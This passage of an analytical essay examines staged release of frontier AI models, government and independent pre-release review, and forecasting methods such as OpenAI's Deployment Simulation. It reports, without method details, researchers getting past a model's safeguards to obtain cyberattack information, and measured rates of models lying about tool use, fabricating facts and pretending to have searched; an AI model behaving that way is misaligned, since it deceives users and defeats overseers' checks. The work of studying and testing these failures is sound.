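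| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and checking of flaws | Identity checks and secure accounts |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and attack tools | Proof of security work, background checks and company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Attack testing of systems such as power grids | In-depth review with the US government, and proof that Red Team Access isn't enough |

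Applicants enter a tier by showing that they are trustworthy, whereas a developer opening a new stage should show that the model and its safeguards are ready for more people. A company can run an excellent system of tiers indefinitely without saying what would justify opening the most dangerous abilities to everyone. It may be right to keep some abilities, such as attacking power grids, permanently restricted.

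### How much a quiet preview proves

Suppose *n* people each use a model once, and each use independently has a probability *p* of causing a certain harm. The chance that no use causes the harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If nothing goes wrong, the company can calculate an upper limit on *p*. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of nothing going wrong, equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*. The company can then be 95% confident, in the statistical sense, that the true rate is no higher than that.

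If 20 firms in a preview each run 5,000 tasks without incident, 100,000 in total, the upper limit on the incident rate is 3 in 100,000. If the company then opens the model to everyone and it handles 100 million tasks a day, that rate would mean 3,000 incidents daily. The true figure may be far lower, even zero, but the preview results can't rule out 3,000.

| True rate of harm | Chance that the preview reveals it | Incidents per day after general release |
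|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 10 |

A preview of this size is therefore good for catching common faults but nearly useless for rare ones. Missing a rare fault is acceptable if the fault is a rude answer, but not if it is a successful attack on a hospital, since even ten of those a day would be a disaster. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one incident a day, the company would need 300 million tasks without incident, which is equivalent to 3,000 such previews or three days of general use.

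Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the company notices every incident. If its monitoring catches only half, the upper limit doubles to 6 in 100,000. Tasks within one firm also resemble each other. For a harm that depends on how a firm has set up its computers, the preview is closer to 20 trials than to 100,000. Even if all 20 firms have no trouble, the problem could still affect up to about 14% of similar firms.

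*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use a small test to forecast rare failures across a much larger number of requests. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a dangerous request that it refuses today might succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The researchers estimate the probability of success for every request in the test, then use the ten highest values to fit a trend for how the highest probability rises as the number of requests grows. They extend this trend to forecast the highest probability in the larger set.

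A test of this method on Claude models used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how dangerous the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method, and a low forecast makes a model look safer than it is. A factor of ten is still a wide margin, and a service handling 100 million requests a day would receive 90,000 in under two minutes. Even so, a company learns more from a preview without incidents if it also measures near-misses.

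### Why partners are a poor sample

The arithmetic also holds only if later users resemble the first ones, but vetting is meant to select first users who are less likely to misuse the model. Project Glasswing's partners had security teams, contracts with Anthropic and a strong interest in keeping their access. If none of them misused the model, that is evidence that Anthropic chose well. It is almost no guide to how often a member of the public would try to misuse it, and running the preview ten times as long would not help.

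The forecasting method has the same limitation. Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and later requests come from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt after a failed attempt, whereas real attackers do. A company has to learn about adaptive attackers in other ways, such as red-teaming, bug bounties and close monitoring after release.

For some harms, use by vetted partners gives better evidence than use by the public. A security firm that gives a model thousands of difficult hacking tasks will see more of how it behaves near the limits of its permissions than ordinary customers would in months. A few dozen such firms would rigorously test whether the model accidentally damages systems while doing legitimate work.

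### When staging matters most

In *Staged release*, the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether staging does much good. He notes that the term has become vague since GPT-2 and can mean releasing a weaker version first, admitting few users at first, or leaving out features such as retraining by customers. When he wrote, few releases advanced the frontier by much and no model had shown warning signs of dangerous abilities, so he saw little need to divide small advances into stages.

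Stein-Perlman's main argument is that staged release makes up for weaknesses in a developer's other precautions, so the worse a company is at testing before release and preventing misuse afterwards, the more it needs stages. Stages would add almost nothing if a developer's tests brought out any dangerous ability, it left a safety margin in case they missed something, its safeguards resisted attack, and its monitoring caught misuse. He didn't think any developer was doing all of this well. He also expected stages to matter more once a modest gain in ability could make a catastrophe possible.

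Project Glasswing fits this argument well. Anthropic restricted a model that could break into major operating systems because it didn't trust its safeguards, and released a comparable one once it did. But restricting access also gave defenders a head start, which the argument leaves out. Even if Anthropic's safeguards had been perfect, software makers would still have needed time to prepare, because another developer might soon have released a similar model without any.

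A company with poor monitoring also can't learn much from a stage, so the companies that most need stages may learn the least from them. Having few users limits the damage even if no one is watching, but someone has to look for faults to find them. Stein-Perlman recommends admitting either trusted users or so few others that the company can watch them closely, and stresses that it has to actually do so.

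A reader who replied to the post added that staging also means initially withholding a model's weights. GPT-2 was an exception only because OpenAI had smaller versions to publish first.

### Who gets in

Companies that stage access give the organisations they select an advantage over competitors. A security company without access might lose customers to one that has it, however good its staff are. By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and Axios observed in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that selective access also lets both companies make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly.

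The unfairness is smaller than it looks for widely used software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, all its users benefit. The unfairness is more serious for organisations that run their own unusual systems and for new security firms. Under Anthropic's October rules, a small testing firm without recognised credentials needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These checks are reasonable for unknown applicants who want help breaking into computers, but they would exclude a good firm that opened six months ago.

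*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, should decide who gets early access. Such a board could admit a wider range of users, which would make the preview more informative. It could also reassure outside auditors that they won't lose access for publishing criticism, a real concern when the company controls their accounts. Anthropic wrote in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for large security projects like Glasswing. In October, Anthropic was still deciding who got access, jointly with the US government for the highest tier.

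### Stages with no fixed end

Neither OpenAI with GPT-2 nor Anthropic with Mythos Preview set a precise condition for moving to the next stage. OpenAI planned to wait a few months unless it found a reason to change that plan. Anthropic waited for safeguards that were "strong enough", without saying how it would measure their strength. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* notes that stages have no standard length, and that serious research on social effects can take from weeks to years.

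Anthropic could have published a firmer condition in April. For example, it might have promised to wait until outside testers had spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak and maintainers had patched 60% of the serious flaws reported in the first month, with a limit of 120 days. Fable 5 would probably have met the testing requirement in June, but it would almost certainly have missed the patching requirement because maintainers had fixed only 14% by late May.

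Anthropic had a fair reason to avoid such a promise, since nobody knew in April how quickly maintainers would work or when a rival would release a similar model. That uncertainty justifies flexibility about the date, and perhaps about the patches, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't say beforehand how well its safeguards had to withstand attack. With a published standard, outsiders could have checked whether the safeguards had passed, and it would have been clear whether the UK institute's progress towards a jailbreak counted for or against release.

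## Review by governments and independent testers

Anthropic itself decided that Fable 5's safeguards were strong enough for general release. An outside reviewer with no product to sell may judge the same evidence more neutrally, but its opinion affects the release only if the developer must act on it or chooses to. The reviews in use in 2026 differ in who starts them, how long they last, what they test and whether they can stop a release.

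In most arrangements for outside review, officials or researchers test a model that its developer has chosen to give them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and SB 53, a 2025 California law, instead require documents from the developer.

| Review | Who or what starts it | How long it lasts | What it examines | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | The developer and CAISI, by agreement | No published length; about a week for two Claude models | Risks to national security | No |
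| US framework of August 2026 | The developer, voluntarily | Up to 30 days | Hacking ability, against a classified threshold | Not on paper |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department | Until the department lifts them | Whatever the department considers a threat | In practice yes, even after launch |
| UK AI Security Institute | The developer, voluntarily | Three working days to about a week in recent cases | Cyberattacks, safeguards and human control | No |
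| METR | The developer, usually | One to three weeks in most known cases | What a model can do on its own | No |
| EU Code of Practice | A plan to put a model on the EU market | Report due by release, with a possible extension | The developer's report on risks | Not by itself |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Report due by release | The developer's published report | No |

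### The testing agreements and the June order

CAISI signed the last three of its five testing agreements in May 2026, which Axios called a sharp change for an administration that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails. The agreements cover security risks, autonomous behaviour and misuse, according to the website Tech Jack Solutions, which also says nobody has publicly confirmed whether they are legally enforceable. Even if they are not, a developer that ignored its agreement would risk antagonising the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and administers export controls.

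On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second route. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to develop a classified way to measure how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies and, if it does, may give the government access for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

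The order puts the 30-day review period before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", not before public release, as press accounts often describe it. The government and the developer then choose those partners together. For a release like Project Glasswing, the review would come before the limited preview, when nobody outside the company has the model yet. The order's threshold also concerns only hacking, so a model that was dangerous in biology but poor at hacking wouldn't qualify.

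The law firm WilmerHale, in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, concluded that the government had no veto and that developers kept control of their release dates. That is a fair reading of the new framework, but the order's protection against licensing is limited, because Section 3(c) provides only that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or permit. Another clause preserves government departments' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

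### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, it received a government directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information about how to carry out a cyberattack, and their finding led to the directive. Anthropic understood that the government believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards.

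CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the directive did not order a general shutdown. In theory, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to know the nationality of every user, including every employee of every business customer, and it chose to disable both models for everyone the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality.

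Anthropic objected that the behaviour was not unique to Fable and considered it routine defensive work. According to Techopedia, researchers could also reproduce it on the older Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

If Anthropic was right, attackers lost very little when Fable became unavailable, since they could get the same help elsewhere. But a method that gets around the safeguards for one modest request might also work for a much more dangerous one, and Fable was more capable than the models in the comparison. The government did not make this stronger argument in its letter. Anthropic's reply addresses the harm in the example better than the weakness that example exposed.

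On 26 June, the government told Anthropic that it could redeploy Mythos. On 30 June, the Commerce Secretary announced the end of the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. Techopedia reports that CAISI tested the classifier and found that it blocked the technique in more than 99% of attempts. The reviewers therefore checked the fix as well as the original problem, which most outside reviewers don't have time to do.

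A patient attacker could still get past a classifier that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time. The classifier is therefore much more useful if Anthropic also notices users who keep trying. The 99% figure does not apply to other techniques that nobody had yet reported.

The repair had a drawback for ordinary customers. RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reported that the restored Fable would send some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to Opus 4.8. Customers who had bought the stronger model would therefore sometimes get the older one for harmless work.

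### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to require approval of each customer or limit the first group to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*.

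The preview began on 26 June and covered the flagship Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna, so even the version designed mainly for speed and low cost was restricted. OpenAI described an approval process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). CAISI tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions.

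On 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would be generally available two days later. Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light". A White House official denied this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and that any testing is voluntary.

OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request, as a short-term step towards a wider release. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. According to Techopedia, however, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly phoned Altman and warned against a public release without prior approval.

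The White House official was probably right legally, since no known order stopped OpenAI from launching. In practice, though, the company could hardly refuse Lutnick's request, because two weeks earlier his department had forced its main rival to withdraw two models within hours. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's use of existing powers a "backdoor" licensing regime.

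Ball and Iwry object mostly on grounds of fairness, but the arrangement was also badly designed. OpenAI had no published standard to meet and no formal way to appeal. If the government had refused to expand the preview, the company would have had trouble working out what to fix.

### What the two interventions cost and changed

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after general release | Before any outside release |
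| How it did so | An export-control directive | A request, reportedly with a warning |
| Effect on customers | Everyone lost access for about 19 days | Nearly everyone waited 13 days |
| Known reason | A reported way round the safeguards | General concern about hacking ability |
| Known result | A retrained classifier, tested by CAISI | No change that OpenAI has publicly attributed to the review |
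| Published standard for release | None | None |

The GPT-5.6 delay disrupted customers much less than losing access to Fable did. People who wanted GPT-5.6 could keep using GPT-5.5 for another 13 days. Fable's customers suddenly lost a model they had just started to build on, and any company considering Anthropic's next model had a new reason to wait.

The restrictions on Fable 5 produced the clearer safety improvement, though. Someone found a particular fault, Anthropic trained a classifier to block it, and a government laboratory tested the result. With GPT-5.6, it's hard to identify anything the government changed. OpenAI had already used the equivalent of 700,000 graphics-chip hours for automated attacks on its safeguards before the preview began. IT Brief UK reported that, at general release, the company said it was taking further steps to restrict access in high-risk jurisdictions.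 That may have been a response to official concerns, but OpenAI didn't present it as one.

OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards obstructed legitimate users, and human red-teaming continued throughout. But only about 20 vetted companies took part, and OpenAI would probably have learned more about false alarms from a larger sample.

Thirty days of government testing before launch might well have caught the fault in Fable 5. The Amazon researchers found it in three days at most, unless they had access before the public did. However, Anthropic's long bug bounty before launch had not turned up a universal jailbreak, and a reviewer with more time would still have to try the right thing.

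### The unpublished framework

The June order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework that was supposed to replace these improvised arrangements, and they finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with those three companies, as well as Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others, but did not plan to publish it.

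The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but private. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a risk to national security, but the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Several officials share responsibility for the review, and no single agency is in charge.

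The officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. This lets the government test something close to what customers will use, but it finds out about any serious fault too late for much more than an extra filter, narrower access or an expensive delay.

During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it, and the company would have to limit its own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier proposals had often overlooked internal deployment. The restriction would reduce the danger from a powerful model operating inside the company. But staff also find faults by using a model, as OpenAI's staff did with the goblins, and 30 days of limited access could leave the developer knowing less about its product at launch.

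Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This exemption seems backwards on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights once they are published. One practical justification is that the open models that most worry the US government come from Chinese companies, which were unlikely to volunteer. Some American developers of open models feared that customers would come to prefer closed models because they seemed to have the government's approval.

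Critics with quite different politics disliked the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, expected a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration had produced. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

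There is a reasonable case for classifying the tests, because a public hacking benchmark would show attackers what the government fears, and developers could train their models to do well, or badly, on it. Those reasons don't apply to the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the choice of trusted partners, and a company can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know whether it will have to undergo one.

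The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies another weakness. The NSA's director helps set the threshold and also decides which models have crossed it, so no outsider would catch a mistake. The paper proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for funding. Adding an assessor would use up some of the 30 days, but the government could keep its tests secret and still have someone check them.

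### The turn to self-policing

As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, the Federation of American Scientists was still objecting that the public had no definition of a covered model.

By then the administration had started to emphasise what President Trump called "self-policing", and on 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with him. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers each company promises: controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee them all. The law firm thought the accord went in the opposite direction from the June order.

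The accord initially had no deadlines. The White House and the companies set some on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They aim to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by the same date.

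An auditor could check month after month whether monitoring works during training, which a 30-day test can't do. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord doesn't give the auditor a veto over a release. The government hasn't explained how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

CAISI was not in a strong position to provide its own check. It lost two directors in 2026, one within days of being hired, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought closer ties to the president might bring the centre more money and influence, while others worried that political appointees could soften its findings. Outsiders would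 have trouble telling whether that had happened without published findings.

The centre also had a new name, because the administration now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its budget was still only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

### How long testers have with a model

Thirty days would be more time than outside testers usually get. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the access times that developers and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so some entries may be wrong. Many developers disclose no times, so the disclosed times may not be typical.

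| Model | Outside tester | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of testing |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
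| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR first received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, which just about meets that standard. The UK institute had three working days with Opus 4.6, 15% of that minimum.

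Testers have said that these periods limit their work. METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in "only three weeks", and it warned in its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that most of the testing had taken a single week. The UK institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, which Anthropic acknowledged was short notice. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, declined to give any formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time.

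Apollo's refusal was more useful than a hurried pass would have been, because people might treat a weak published result as approval.

A short test can reveal a serious problem, as the UK institute's brief first round on Fable 5 did, but finding nothing in a short test is very weak evidence that a system has no faults that take longer to find. Suppose a team has the same chance of finding a certain fault each day and needs 15 working days on average. It would find the fault about 18% of the time in three days, 28% in five and 74% in 20.

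It also matters how long before release a developer receives the results. METR gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. That is enough time to adjust a filter or postpone the launch, but not to retrain the model. Unless a developer is willing to delay the release, its outside testers are mostly helping to write the system card and improve the next model.

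### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director at the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the US wanted to secure its own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official confirmed the request.

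Anthropic had already left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. This was odd, because Fable 5.1 has identical weights and was for general use. British officials could presumably have used Fable like any other customer, but its safeguards would have hidden the hacking abilities they most needed to measure. OpenAI did give the institute GPT-6 Astra before release.

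A short head start for American defenders makes some sense, because a model's home government will want to know first if the model can break into government computers. But the request shut out a British reviewer with about eight times CAISI's budget when CAISI had stopped publishing. The US government also gave no public date by which the British would get access.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The following month, the institute tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. The gap in access was brief, but it showed that the institute can test an American model before launch only if the company offers it and the US government doesn't object.

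### Reports before release in the EU and California

A developer with a duty to report must do so whether or not it invites outside testers, and the authorities can compare what it promised with what it did. The drawback is that the developer writes the report itself.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, applies its safety chapter to the most capable general-purpose models. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and those that don't sign still have to comply with the Act by other means. By the time a signatory puts a model on the EU market, it must give the European Commission's AI Office a model report. The report has to include:

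- a description of the model and how the company expects it to behave
- the company's reasons for believing that the risks are acceptable
- how it identified, tested and reduced those risks
- any available reports from independent outside evaluators, subject to limits on confidentiality
- any important changes the model makes to the wider picture of risk

The AI Office can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it believes the company is acting in good faith and promptly receives an interim version. A model may be on sale for up to three weeks before officials see all the evidence. The company doesn't have to wait for approval, whether the full report is on time or late.

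Signatories also promise not to release a model unless they judge its risks acceptable, but they define "acceptable" in their own safety frameworks. The AI Act gives the Commission separate powers to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Those powers were due to apply from August 2026 and could stop a release, and the report gives the Commission a reason to use them.

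California's SB 53 requires less before release, but more of what it requires is public. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on its use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer.

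Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require outside evaluation, so a company could comply by reporting that there was none. Other states have started to ask for more, and Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois now requires safety audits.

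The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions, and the penalty comes after the release. But it also applies when a large developer breaks its own published framework, which makes the developer's voluntary commitments legally binding. A company can still weaken its framework first if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

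## Integration difficulty as a reason for rigid gates

A review before release costs a developer time and customers, and the GPT-5.6 preview showed that this can happen without any visible change to the model. A developer needs a good reason to make such reviews strict. Unger and Eppinger's study of ten companies suggests one, because the companies that found it hard to assemble and try their products tended to have stricter gates. Turned into advice, the argument has four premises:

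1. If a whole system is slow and expensive to assemble and try, its makers can try it only a few times.
2. With so few rounds, they can't count on a later one to reveal what an earlier one missed.
3. They therefore have to catch errors by reviewing the work before they commit to it.
4. A review catches errors reliably only if nobody can relax its criteria under pressure.

It follows that the harder a system is to integrate, the more rigid its gates should be.

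Suppose each round of building and testing finds half of the remaining faults. A software team that runs five rounds is left with about 3% of the original faults. A turbine maker that can run only one round is left with 50%, and needs a review that catches 94% of the remaining faults to match the software team.

The third premise assumes that reviewers have evidence besides trials of the whole system. Turbine engineers do, since they can calculate the stress on a blade and test the blade on a rig before the turbine is built. Nobody can calculate from a model's weights how it will treat a confused customer. Most of the evidence for an AI review comes from trying the model, so the review will be weaker if realistic trials are difficult.

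### Three kinds of difficulty

"Integration difficulty" can refer to three problems for an AI company: connecting the model to tools and products, testing the result under realistic conditions, and fitting it into customers' work.

Joining a finished model to tools and products is usually easy. Within four weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had added an appendix to the system card about dots, a new kind of product made up of always-on agents that run on the same model. That pace is closer to software development than to turbine manufacturing. This is only one case, though, and some additions are expensive to run, such as monitoring every customer task in which Astra uses tools.

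Realistic trials are much harder because millions of people will use a model for purposes no tester has thought of, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, websites and other programs. A developer can simulate some of this, but to test the rest it would have to let an untested model act on real systems, which could cause the harm it is testing for.

Fitting a model into customers' work is slow, and the developer sees little of it. A bank might connect the model to its payment system, write its own instructions and decide which actions need a person's approval. Those choices affect how safe the model is. OpenAI tested models in workplace software with tasks designed to invite mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases and data leaks. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of tasks, but in 8.0% when it had a written policy on when to ask for confirmation.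 Astra did so in 3.4% of tasks without the policy and 3.0% with it. OpenAI's users get the policy by default, but a business that writes its own instructions might leave it out.

Once a car company has a working prototype, it can test it on the road. An AI company can assemble a new version in an afternoon and still have no way to test it under realistic conditions. Under the engineering rule, easy assembly favours many rounds and flexible gates, as at Microsoft, but difficult trials favour strict gates, as at Siemens Westinghouse. Difficulty in customers' work doesn't clearly favour either, because the complete system doesn't exist until the customer has built it, and by then the developer's own review is over.

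More rounds of testing also don't make up for unrealistic tests. If 20% of a model's faults appear only in real use, and each round finds half of the other faults that remain, five rounds leave 22.5% of the faults and fifty still leave about 20%. In that case, making the tests more realistic would help the company more than adding rounds.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI has tried to make its trials more realistic by replaying old conversations with new models. It calls the method Deployment Simulation and published it in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

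1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove anything that identifies the user, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Count how often each known kind of misbehaviour occurs, and treat that rate as a forecast for the new model.
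5. After release, run the same count on real conversations and compare the result with the forecast.

Another AI model reads and labels each reply to count the cases of each behaviour. If it finds *K* cases in *N* replies, the forecast rate is (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), which is almost the same as *K*/*N* but never zero. The error is the larger of forecast ÷ actual and actual ÷ forecast. For example, if the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5.

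The fifth step sets this method apart from most safety tests. A forecast can turn out to be wrong, whereas a model's score on a set of difficult questions isn't a prediction. Outsiders could therefore judge a company's gate by its record if the company published the comparisons. In a forum post also titled *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the researchers argue that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards, not just obstacle courses".

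The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, coding work and conversations with attached files, so it represents ordinary chat better than it represents overall use of the models.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, and dishonesty, such as lying about tool use. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March, before the release, and revised them in April after improving the method. Nobody on the team had looked at the real results by then, so the revised forecasts were blind, though not strictly made in advance.

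### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A company deciding on a release will first want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Across three releases, some kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, did so in seven, about what random guessing would achieve.

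That comparison slightly overstates the simulation's advantage, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories than simply assuming that every rate would stay as it had been with GPT-5.2, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate on average (p = 0.66). It did beat the simple assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

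| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation would have given OpenAI a good estimate of the increase. The worst of the 20 forecasts was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation suggested that this would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

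Williams and colleagues looked for the source of such errors by using GPT-5.4 to regenerate replies in its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference between the new replies and the real ones had to come from the replay software. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the product, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that their system for generating replies differed from the one that served customers, and they say they have since fixed the problem.

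Even easy assembly doesn't help much if the company sells a different assembly from the one it tested. This problem is at least easier to solve than users' unpredictability, which mattered less than the researchers had expected.

A rigid gate would work poorly with errors of this size. If OpenAI had set a limit of 30 per 100,000 for every behaviour, the forecasts for 14 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours would have been under it, but four of those 14 exceeded it in real use. (No real company would use one limit for both hate and overconfidence, but it simplifies the arithmetic.) To allow for another 21-fold error, OpenAI would have to require forecasts below about 1.4 per 100,000. Only one of the 20 forecasts was that low, so the gate would stop almost every model.

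The method also can't measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. A harm just below that rate would happen nearly 500 times in 100 million messages. The method is also of little help with new uses, because it replays past conversations. For example, OpenAI had no conversations with dots to replay before dots existed.

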